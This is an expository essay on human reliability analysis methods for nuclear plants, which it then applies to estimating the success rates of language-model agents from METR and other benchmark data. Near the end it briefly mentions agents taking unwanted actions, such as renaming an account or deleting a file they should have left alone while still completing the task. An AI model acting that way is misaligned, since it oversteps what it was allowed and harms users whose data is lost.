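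SLIM's estimate depends on the reference tasks as much as on the equation. If the better of the two failed one time in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the first version would give 0.0021 for the tank operator. Experts can use SLIM to rate a single step or a whole emergency response, but the reference tasks must be of the same scale and general kind as the action being rated. To rate a whole action, they therefore need at least two similar whole actions with measured failure rates, and Chandler and colleagues warn NASA that finding them may take considerable work.

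### ATHEANA

In ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which Brookhaven National Laboratory developed for the NRC in the 1990s, analysts spend most of their effort on the context in which operators act. Its developers reasoned that trained operators seldom do something dangerous when an accident follows the expected course, but do so when the plant behaves in a way that makes the wrong action look right. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how a team finds such situations.

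The team includes operators, trainers and engineers as well as HRA analysts. It first describes the base case, the course everybody expects the accident to take, including the gauge readings, the procedures and the timing of each cue. It then lists the human failures that would matter and the unsafe acts that could cause them, such as turning off a pump that the reactor needs. Next, it looks for weaknesses in what the operators know and expect. They may have practiced one version of the accident so often in the simulator that they expect to see it again, or they may follow an informal rule, such as acting before the automatic system does whenever practical.

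With these weaknesses in mind, the team searches for deviations from the base case that would exploit them. It adds complications, such as a second equipment failure, and then asks how the crew might discover its mistake: what new cues would arrive, when, how compelling they would be, and who else might be there to notice. The team drops any scenario in which recovery is very likely. For each one that remains, the experts agree on a probability that the crew commits the unsafe act. If the contexts do not overlap, then

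P(failure) = P(context 1) × P(unsafe act in context 1) + P(context 2) × P(unsafe act in context 2) + …

This is a sum over different situations in which the action might take place. The action itself stays whole.

The worked example in ATHEANA's 1996 report is a small leak of reactor coolant. Emergency pumps replace the lost water, and the unsafe act is to turn them off because the instruments wrongly show that the reactor has enough water. The analysts put the frequency of the leak at 0.02 per year, the probability that the water-level reading misleads the crew at 0.5, and the probability that two of the four pressure indicators are stuck high at 0.01. Their only judgment about people was the probability that the crew then stops the pumps and fails to correct the mistake, which they put at 0.15. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.000015 per year, or about once in 67,000 years.

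### Wrong intentions

The best argument for judging the whole action concerns crews that deliberately do the wrong thing because they believe it is right. The argument is that an operator who understands the situation will seldom leave out a step for long, because he will notice that the plant is not responding as expected, while one who misunderstands it can perform every step perfectly and still fail. *New methods for human reliability analysis* makes the broader point that the human actions behind serious accidents differ in character from the errors that conventional analyses model.

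*Human errors of commission revisited* (Dougherty, 1997) reconstructs a real leak at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska in July 1992. It was the night before a public holiday, and the technical adviser on duty came from a different team. A safety valve stuck open. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, and the two gauges that would have revealed the error were on a back panel, out of the crew's sight. The adviser noticed the mismatch on a computer display and reported it. But the operator at the panel said his gauge was right, and the supervisor believed him because the two normally worked together. The crew then apparently shut down two of the three emergency pumps, as the procedure directed for the pressure they thought they had.

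The operator read his gauge correctly, and the crew turned off the pumps it meant to turn off. An analyst could add up THERP's error rates for misreading gauges and choosing wrong switches without including anything that went wrong that night. (The consequences were negligible, and one official review praised the crew's teamwork.)

Defenders of decomposition can reply that the analyst should add a branch for diagnosis at the start of the tree. If the crew misdiagnoses the problem with probability d, and slips with probability s after a correct diagnosis, the action fails with probability d + (1 − d)s. NARA's developers did this even though their method descends from HEART. They give a nominal HEP of 0.2 for identifying a situation from a complex pattern of alarms, and they tell the analyst to assess the response separately. If the response is as simple as the tank operator's, with s at 0.0070,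 the total failure probability is 0.206.

That reply answers the objection to leaving diagnosis out, but it also shows that the small steps can matter very little. Halving the probability of every slip in this example would lower the total only to 0.203. When a crew is quite likely to misunderstand the situation, it is more useful for the analyst to study why than to refine error rates for switches. When the diagnosis is obvious, as when an operator changes tanks on a normal day, d is close to zero and slips account for almost all of the risk. The argument from intention is therefore strong for emergencies with misleading signs but weak for routine work.

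### What one number already includes

Advocates of holistic quantification also point out that people can observe whole actions. An instructor at a simulator sees whether the crew cooled the reactor in time, and an incident report records how the event ended. A failure rate counted from such outcomes includes all slips, corrections and effects of one step on the next, so nobody has to estimate those separately. That would be an advantage because such estimates can greatly affect the result. In Bell and Swain's analysis of a leak, the judgment about how much one operator depended on the other could change it thirtyfold.

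But HEART, SLIM and ATHEANA do not get their numbers by counting whole actions at the plant in question. HEART's error-producing conditions rest on experimental and epidemiological studies, and Williams acknowledged in 1988 that the nuclear industry was withholding its endorsement of the method partly because he had not published the database. NARA draws on a database of human errors that was also not public when Chandler and colleagues wrote. ATHEANA's probabilities come from a panel's consensus. SLIM comes closest to using such counts if its reference tasks have measured failure rates, although experts still have to supply the estimates for tasks between them.

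HEART builds dependence and recovery into the descriptions of its task types, as the phrase "with some checking" in type F shows. The nominal HEP therefore reflects an ordinary amount of checking for tasks of that type. If the second operator at a particular plant spends the whole time on the telephone, the analyst can apply the condition for inadequate checking, which multiplies the HEP by up to 3, but cannot remove the effect of checking from the nominal HEP itself. An analyst who chooses type F and then credits a second person risks counting the same check twice. SLIM has no procedure for dependence or recovery, so its estimates include them only to the extent that the reference tasks do, or that the experts considered them when choosing the factors. French et al. (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, concluded that no method yet incorporated everything researchers understand about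 how individuals, teams and organizations behave.

Giving each action a single failure probability also doesn't account for dependence between actions. If the same crew has to perform two actions in one accident, the analyst still needs the probability that both fail. Chandler and colleagues suggest that NARA users borrow a dependence model from another method, such as THERP.

### How much rests on one judgment

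Dougherty's 1997 paper also attacks ATHEANA, even though he had asked for a method centered on context. He objects to its term for a dangerous situation, "error-forcing context", because he argues that if the situation really forces the act, the crew had no chance of success and did not make an error. His main complaint is about the 0.15 in the leak example. The analysts had justified it solely by the possibility that the event would happen between two and six in the morning, and had given no credit for the many chances a crew has to discover such a mistake.

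He therefore breaks the judgment into steps. He starts from 0.032, another method's probability of noticing the symptoms but misinterpreting them, and multiplies it by 6 for the early hour. He then multiplies by the probability that the technical adviser would miss the error, 0.5, and the probability that the support staff called in from home would miss it, 0.14, which gives 0.013. Over the next few hours the leak would produce new and stronger signs, such as rising pressure and radiation in the containment building, so he multiplies by 0.14 twice more. The result is 0.00025, which is 600 times lower than 0.15, and the yearly frequency of the accident falls from 0.000015 to 0.000000025.

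The recalculation shows that a reviewer can challenge every factor in a decomposed estimate, but it is less convincing as evidence that 0.15 was wrong. The factors of 0.5 and 0.14 are THERP's values for high and moderate dependence, and Dougherty chose them by judgment. If the support staff and the later signs were as dependent on the crew's first impression as he assumes the adviser was, all three factors of 0.14 would become 0.5. The result would then be 0.012, nearly fifty times his figure and about a twelfth of ATHEANA's. At Fort Calhoun the supervisor had clear information from the adviser and set it aside, which gives reason to doubt that later warnings would be nearly independent. Most of the factor of 600 between the two estimates therefore depends on how independent one assumes each new chance of recovery to be, which splitting the action did not settle.

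Defenders of THERP also complain that the action is loosely defined, and Chandler and colleagues give this some support by rating the reproducibility of both HEART and SLIM as low. Two HEART analysts can match the same action to different task types, and a small change in how they describe the situation can change the type. Two groups using SLIM can choose different factors and different reference tasks. Other HRA methods have this problem too. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), critics of HRA in general frequently complain that practitioners are inconsistent and that the methods rest on differing assumptions.

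A figure for the whole action can give an engineer some idea what to fix, so the last complaint is only partly fair. HEART's table lists a remedy for nearly every error-producing condition. For poor feedback, the remedy is a task analysis to find where operators need information. In the SLIM example, raising the rating for labels from 40 to 80 would raise the index to 78 and lower the failure probability from 0.0076 to 0.0012. Neither method identifies which label is bad. To find it, the engineer needs a list of steps like THERP's, which would lead straight to the new tank's valve, whose switch sits among others that look like it. ATHEANA's search is better at finding faults that belong to no single step. At Fort Calhoun, it could have drawn attention to the two pressure gauges on the back panel. A table of error rates for reading gauges could not have done so, because the operator had read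 his gauge correctly.

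## Methods that split an action into a few parts

Many nuclear analysts now use an approach between THERP and the holistic methods. They split an action only where its parts fail in different ways, which usually means separating what the crew has to work out from what it has to do. For example, they count turning ten similar switches on one panel as one part, because whatever makes an operator slip on one could cause a slip on any of them. They count working out whether to turn the switches as a separate part.

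The case for splitting an action into thinking and doing is that the same condition can affect them very differently, so no single multiplier on the chance of error could be right for both. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) gives separate multipliers for each. If a procedure does not match the situation, a crew is 17 times as likely to misunderstand what is happening, but only 1.1 times as likely to slip while carrying out its response. Heavy protective clothing makes a slip 1.5 times as likely and does not affect understanding.

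Recovery differs too. An operator who opens the wrong valve may soon notice that the plant is not responding as it should. A crew that has misunderstood the plant cannot check itself so simply, because the misunderstanding also affects how it interprets the plant's response.

### SPAR-H: one cut

SPAR-H separates only diagnosis from action. The analyst takes the HFE as the risk model defines it. In the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst first decides whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both, then rates the performance shaping factors, calculates the HEP and adjusts it for dependence. Diagnosis covers the crew's thinking in general and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. The nominal HEP for action is 0.001, which comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. Boring and Blackman explain in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*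 (2007) that each of the eight factors typically has one multiplier for nominal conditions, one for degraded and one for severely degraded, and that some also have one for unusually good conditions.

Suppose that a reactor loses all the feedwater that normally carries away its heat. As a last resort the crew can "feed and bleed": pump cold water into the reactor's coolant system and let hot water and steam out through relief valves. This is the measure that the operators at Davis-Besse put off in 1985. In a SPAR-H analysis that the NRC cites, the analysts left out diagnosis because they considered the need for action obvious. They judged the time barely adequate, which multiplies the HEP by 10, and the stress high, which doubles it:

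HEP = 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02

The result is broadly consistent with the industry's own risk assessments, in which ten comparable figures have a geometric mean of 0.013. But the analysts left out diagnosis. Including it, even at its nominal 0.01, would have raised the total to 0.03, and the hesitation at Davis-Besse is a reason to include it.

Leaving the definition of the HFE to the risk model also has a drawback, because the estimated chance of failure then depends on how the engineers divide the same work into events. If they enter feed and bleed as one event, its HEP is 0.02. If they enter starting the pumps and opening the relief valves as two events, and the analyst rates both the same way, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.04 before any adjustment for dependence.

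### A clock or a decision tree, followed by THERP

The US power industry commonly uses one method for the cognitive part of an action and THERP for its execution. Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter describe how the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) built this combination into its HRA Calculator, software that it began developing in 2001. The program offers a choice of methods, as Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability*, explains, and the scarcity of data makes engineering judgment a key part of any analysis. With Pc for the probability that cognition fails and Pe for the probability that execution fails after sound cognition,

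HEP = Pc + (1 − Pc) × Pe

One way to get Pc is from a clock. The HCR/ORE method (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments) treats a cognitive failure as a failure to respond in time. The analyst estimates the median time m that crews need and how widely their times vary, ideally from simulator runs at the plant. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, the probability that a crew takes longer than the available time T is

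P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)

where σ measures the spread and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analyzed completion times from EPRI's simulator experiments and arrived at a σ of 0.28 for actions in the control room. With that spread and a median of 10 minutes, 7.4 percent of crews would be late if they had 15 minutes, 0.67 percent if they had 20, and 0.004 percent if they had 30.

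The last figure is hard to believe as the probability of a cognitive failure. Some crews fail because they misunderstand what is happening, and another ten minutes may not correct that. EPRI therefore published the cause-based decision tree method as a supplement in 1992. It has eight trees, each for one cause of cognitive failure. Four concern the information that reaches the crew, such as a misleading gauge, and four concern the procedure, such as an instruction that the crew misinterprets. At each fork the analyst answers a question about the plant, such as whether the control room has an accurate indication. Each branch ends in a probability, and the analyst adds the probabilities from the eight trees.

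For execution, the analyst lists the steps and looks up their error rates, as in any THERP analysis. The tank operator's three steps have a combined HEP of 0.014 in an emergency. If the median crew responds in 10 minutes and has 20 minutes to do so, the total is 0.0067 + 0.9933 × 0.014 = 0.021. With 30 minutes, the total drops to 0.014, nearly all of it from the switches and the meter. An analyst who considered only timing would conclude that the plant should improve its labels, even if the real danger was a misleading gauge.

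According to *Towards and Improved HRA Quantification Model*, the trees' developers built them "in a somewhat intuitive way", without starting from research on how thinking fails. The NRC adds that the basis for the method's recovery values is unclear. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement that the NRC and EPRI developed together. It has fifteen trees for failures such as ignoring a key alarm, dismissing critical data or delaying a response, and a panel of experts supplied its probabilities. The tree for dismissed data fits the supervisor's mistake at Fort Calhoun.

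### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways to fail

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single HRA method, or at least for guidance on when to use each method. That request led to IDHEAS-ECA, which its developers meant to also cover work outside the control room, such as connecting portable pumps after an earthquake.

The analyst first identifies the critical tasks in an action. A critical task is one that the crew must perform for the action to succeed. The analyst then decides which of five mental functions, which the NRC calls macrocognitive functions, each critical task requires:

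- detection, or noticing cues and gathering information;
- understanding, or making sense of that information;
- decisionmaking, or choosing a response;
- action execution;
- interteam coordination, which applies only when separate teams have to work together.

Failure of any required function is a cognitive failure mode, and any one of them makes the critical task fail. For each mode the analyst calculates

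P(mode) = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

The base HEP depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. If all three are favorable, the base HEP is 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other functions. Each w is the weight of another adverse condition, such as fatigue or a vague procedure. R is a factor for recovery, normally 1. Weights of 2 and 3 combine to give 4, whereas multiplying them, as in HEART, would give 6. The formula can still give probabilities above 1. In an extremely rare kind of accident, the base HEP for understanding is 0.3, and a procedure that does not match the situation would raise it to 5.1.

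The probabilities combine by the series rule, first over the modes of each critical task and then over the critical tasks:

Pc = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

A separate term, Pt, is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. The complete estimate is

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

In its worked example of feed and bleed, the NRC treats the whole action as one critical task and leaves out interteam coordination because the control-room crew acts alone.

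| Function | Adverse conditions | Base HEP | Multiplier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several competing signals, but fewer than seven | 0.003 | 1 | 0.0030 |
| Understanding | None | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Decisionmaking | Emotional stress | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.0012 |
| Action execution | Many steps (in the base HEP); time pressure | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0030 |

Pc = 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997 = 0.0082

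The crew has roughly 18 to 22 minutes and needs 8 to 11. With lognormal distributions for both times, Pt is 0.00005 and the HEP stays at 0.0082. Other plausible distributions give a Pt of up to 0.0035, which would raise the HEP to 0.012.

SPAR-H gave 0.02 for the same event. Its analysts considered the time barely adequate, while the IDHEAS-ECA analysts thought the crew would need only about half the available time. Without its multiplier for time, SPAR-H would have given 0.002, so the difference between the two methods' estimates has little to do with how each splits the action.

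Neither figure accounts for a crew that is reluctant to act. The NRC notes that an analyst who expects hesitation can rate the decision as a conflict between goals, which has a base HEP of 0.14. With the same emotional stress, the probability of a failed decision becomes 0.168 and the total rises from 0.0082 to 0.17. Reluctance to take a drastic step is then about twenty times as likely to cause failure as everything else in the table combined. THERP's tables of switch and meter errors would not have revealed this, and a single rating for the whole action could have hidden it.

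### Who decides what counts as a critical task?

The analyst decides how finely to split an action, with some guidance from the NRC. The NRC recommends starting with the whole HFE as one critical task and using "as few critical tasks as possible". The analyst should split it only if different conditions apply to different parts, and should stop at a level for which error data or informed judgment exists. The NRC warns that too fine a split tends to hide the context, but also says that no rule for the level of detail works everywhere.

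The choice affects the result because each critical task adds its own failure modes. A task that requires the first four functions has an HEP of at least 0.0022, even in the best conditions. Ten such tasks have a combined HEP of at least 0.022. If an analyst split feed and bleed into pumping water in and letting it out, and gave both parts the ratings in the table, Pc would double to 0.016. The NRC's guidance rules out that split because the same conditions apply throughout. The guidance is less helpful when conditions change gradually, such as when a crew tires over several hours.

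Keeping a long action whole has the opposite problem, because the number of steps affects the calculation only through the choice between "a few" and "many". If the analyst decides that feed and bleed has only a few steps, the base HEP for execution falls to 0.0001 and the total to 0.0055. Once an action counts as having "many" steps, fifteen straightforward steps can get the same rating as fifty.

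### Are the failure modes independent?

The formulas multiply success probabilities without correcting for dependence. This can be valid because the NRC defines most of the failure modes on the assumption that the earlier functions succeeded. A failure of understanding, for example, means that the crew had the right information but misread the situation. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these gives the exact probability that every function succeeds.

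The figures used may not be conditional probabilities, although the method defines them that way. The NRC drew its base HEPs and weights from many separate sources, including plant records and laboratory experiments, and filled gaps by interpolation and judgment. Where it knew that a condition was harmful but had no usable error rates, it entered a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. Data of this kind seldom show how often people misunderstand a situation after detecting everything correctly. If the figures are averages over all crews, the product probably overstates the risk.

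With so few parts, the overstatement cannot be large. If the four failures in the example always occurred together, the HEP would be 0.003, the largest of the four, instead of 0.0082. Four parts can never produce an error of more than a factor of four in this direction, whereas a series of 69 steps with an error rate of 0.01 each can produce one of fifty. The analyst also has no dependence levels to assign between the steps of the action. (In the industry's combination, THERP's levels still apply to execution.)

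Dependence matters more for recovery, where the analyst still has to make a judgment. The NRC provides no standard values for R and writes that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". It also warns that much of its data comes from people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it, so an analyst who credits further checking may count the same checking twice. In the 2017 method, experts estimated recovery factors of 2 to 20 for well-trained control-room crews. If those factors applied to every failure mode in feed and bleed, Pc would range from 0.0041 to 0.0004.

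The split between errors and lack of time raises a similar difficulty. Analysts estimate Pc assuming that the crew has enough time, and Pt assuming that it works at a normal pace without complications. A crew that misreads the situation, notices and starts again may make no lasting error and still finish too late. If analysts credited the recovery in Pc without lengthening the time used to estimate Pt, the action would look safer than it is. Xing and colleagues list dependence within a single HFE among the subjects for further development.

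## The two positions applied to language-model agents

IDHEAS-ECA splits a critical task into at most five parts, so ignoring dependence between them can overstate the chance of failure by at most a factor of five. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, so the choice between per-step and whole-trajectory estimates matters far more.

### How far a small error rate reaches

The per-step view begins with the series rule. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use these two assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s. After H steps the chance of success is p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, so

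H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at even odds. An agent that improves from 98 to 99 percent accuracy per step goes from 34 steps to 69. The next doubling, to 138 steps, requires a gain of only half a percentage point, and the one after that requires a quarter of a point. These gains would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests hide progress on long tasks. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because accuracy per step falls as a run goes on in their own experiments.

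### A half-life for agents

The formula needs a number of steps, which is hard to define for an agent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by measuring a task's length as the time a human would need for it. His model concerns the hazard rate, which is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. He assumes that this rate is the same for every minute of human time. If the hazard is λ per minute, and we cut a task of t minutes into many tiny slices and multiply the chances of getting through each, the product approaches

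P(success) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half of the time. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same curve, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length for 80 percent success is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the half-life, or about a third, because three stretches at 80 percent each give 0.8³ = 0.51.

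Under this model, a task's chance of success does not depend on how finely an analyst splits it. An hour's work has the same chance whether the analyst treats it as one task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as one twenty-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. That would answer Dougherty's complaint that decomposition has no objective stopping rule, because every stopping point would give the same result.

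Ord compared the model with data from METR, a research organization that had timed people on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning and then given the tasks to agents. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80 percent rate on tasks that take them 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for the 80 percent rate, and Ord considers the difference within the noise. His curve fitted the results better than METR's own curve for some agents and worse for others. He judged it about as good overall, which is impressive because his model has only one adjustable number and METR's has two. But he compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test.

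Ord treats the constant-hazard model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes, though he doesn't claim that the hazard is exactly constant. He also warns that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of tasks, because METR's tasks could be scored automatically and involved no other agents.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent because he halves the rate once for each doubling of task length instead of once every hour and a half.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the curve may combine results from people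 of different ability.

### Does the hazard fall during a run?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at 0.37. This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents. For a given half-life, the chances of success are:

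| Length of task | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the half-life | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the half-life | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the half-life | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given half-life, the revision predicts more success on very long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds if its hazard were constant, but only up to about three seconds if k is 0.6. It is not clear that the Weibull curve is the right one. Hamilton found that it fitted seven models better than METR's curve did and seven worse. Ord notes that the task lengths the two curves predict for 99 percent success differ by a factor of 20, and that the data do not favor either curve.

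Better measurements of the same kind would not settle whether the hazard falls *within* a run, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but that its half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks of each length and 100 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 72 percent of the 10-minute tasks and 29 percent of the 80-minute tasks, with nearly all of the 80-minute successes coming from the easier half. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, an agent with the same 10-minute success rate would succeed on only 7 percent of the 80-minute tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks whose hazards are all constant, or even from tasks whose hazards all rise.

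Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a ten-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult twenty-minute task. The chance that both short runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that the long one does (56 percent in the example above). Under a constant hazard, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary half-life. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was shorter than the half-life by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means that the hazard rises during a task.

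Even that conclusion assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao tested something similar by asking two open models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task was longer, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. If METR's long tasks are also harder from the start, the figure of 1.6 is probably too high. The curves are still useful for predicting success on similar tasks of a given length, but they don't show whether an agent halfway through a task is now more likely to finish it.

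Ord had asked for tests on other tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs overall. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 93 percent of runs on tasks that take a human up to five minutes and in 80 percent on tasks of two hours or more. The longer tasks take a human at least 24 times as long, so if the hazard per human minute were constant, the success rate on them would be 17 percent or less. Human time is evidently a poor measure of the number of steps in these tasks. Khanal and colleagues report that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from the agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

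They conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76 percent of short tasks and 22 percent of long ones, while they calculated that a constant hazard would give 33 percent on the long tasks. But they assumed that the long tasks were four times as long as the short ones, and by their own definitions the ratio is at least six. With a ratio of six, the prediction is 19 percent, slightly below the observed 22 percent.

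### A million steps without an error

The best result for the per-step view comes from a system designed to make that view's assumptions nearly true. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. An agent that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would have about a 50 percent chance of completing the first 693 without an error.

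Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each prompt contained only the rules, a strategy for finding the next move, the previous move and the current position, so a long record of earlier work could not mislead the model. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

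If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one and needs a lead of k votes, then

P(correct decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of completing n moves is this probability to the power n. With p at 0.999, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. A lead of two votes raises the chance of success to 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. This is the parallel rule at work inside the series rule: each extra vote makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely. The system solved the puzzle without a single error.

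The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. As a check, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000 each pass would contain only about ten errors. Even if the second pass had a 5 percent chance of repeating each one, which is roughly THERP's "low" dependence, there would most likely be no overlap. The full run is a stronger test because it had a million steps. With low dependence, the first three votes would all have been wrong at two or three of those steps, and the run would have failed if they had agreed on a wrong answer.

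Some dependence between errors remained. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one step needed 18 votes. Discarding suspicious replies reduced these double errors, and this mattered more than the small effect on the average error rate.

An analyst could use the multiplied estimate here because the steps were alike, their number was known, and Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a random sample of steps before the full run. They also put the strategy in the prompt, much as Bell and Swain assumed a correct diagnosis before adding up the operators' slips. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from the insight needed to find a plan, which they mostly leave to future work. If an agent has to work out the steps itself, the formula does not include the chance that it chooses the wrong ones.

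### Counting complete runs

Most agents choose their own steps, carry their mistakes forward and sometimes repair them. The argument for a whole-trajectory estimate is that an analyst can count failed runs without modeling any of this. For the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", the analyst would count one failed run and would not have to decide whether one step failed or eighty.

Counting the outcomes of whole runs is especially valuable when runs fall into distinct groups. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, describe a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop and rarely recovers. An average error rate per step would describe neither the good runs nor the bad ones. Chen and colleagues call the assumption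 that errors are independent a useful null model rather than an established law.

Counting failed runs measures how often an agent fails at a whole task, whereas HEART and ATHEANA estimate the probability of failure for a whole action. METR, for example, typically has each model attempt each of about 230 tasks eight times.

A measurement applies only to the tasks measured, and fitting a curve to predict success at other task lengths reintroduces assumptions. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimated task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half of the time (its 50 percent length) was 12 hours. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the estimate fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent length of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised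 the 80 percent length by as much as a factor of two. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80 percent lengths are off by a factor of about ten.

METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

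### Any success or every success

Researchers use two similar symbols for repeated attempts at a task. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability q, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

pass^k = q^k

Pass@k and pass^k apply the parallel and series rules to runs instead of steps. If y of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(y, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − y, k)/C(n, k). With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 percent. The analyst calculates these estimates for each task separately before averaging over tasks.

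The order of averaging and multiplying matters a great deal. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, of 25 percent. (Khanal and colleagues print the second figure as "pass@8", which is impossible, since pass@8 cannot be lower than the success rate of a single attempt.) Raising the average of 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2 percent. The results differ because the agent almost always succeeds on some tasks and often fails on others. The same pattern appears in METR's data. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

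Both τ-bench figures can be correct, depending on how the agent is used. A shop that gives the agent one randomly chosen task eight times has a 25 percent chance of eight successes, compared with 2 percent for a shop that gives it eight different tasks drawn at random.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can have an agent write five versions of a program, test them all and discard the bad ones should use pass@5. A mistaken payment or deletion can't be discarded, because the money or data is already gone. For irreversible actions like these, the relevant figure is pass^k, where k is the number of times the agent will act. Pass@k rises with more attempts, even when each attempt is another chance to do damage.

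For such actions, an analyst also needs to count the runs that did harm separately from task failures. An agent can finish its task and still delete a file it should have left alone, and the test would record a success.

### Judging a run from its whole record

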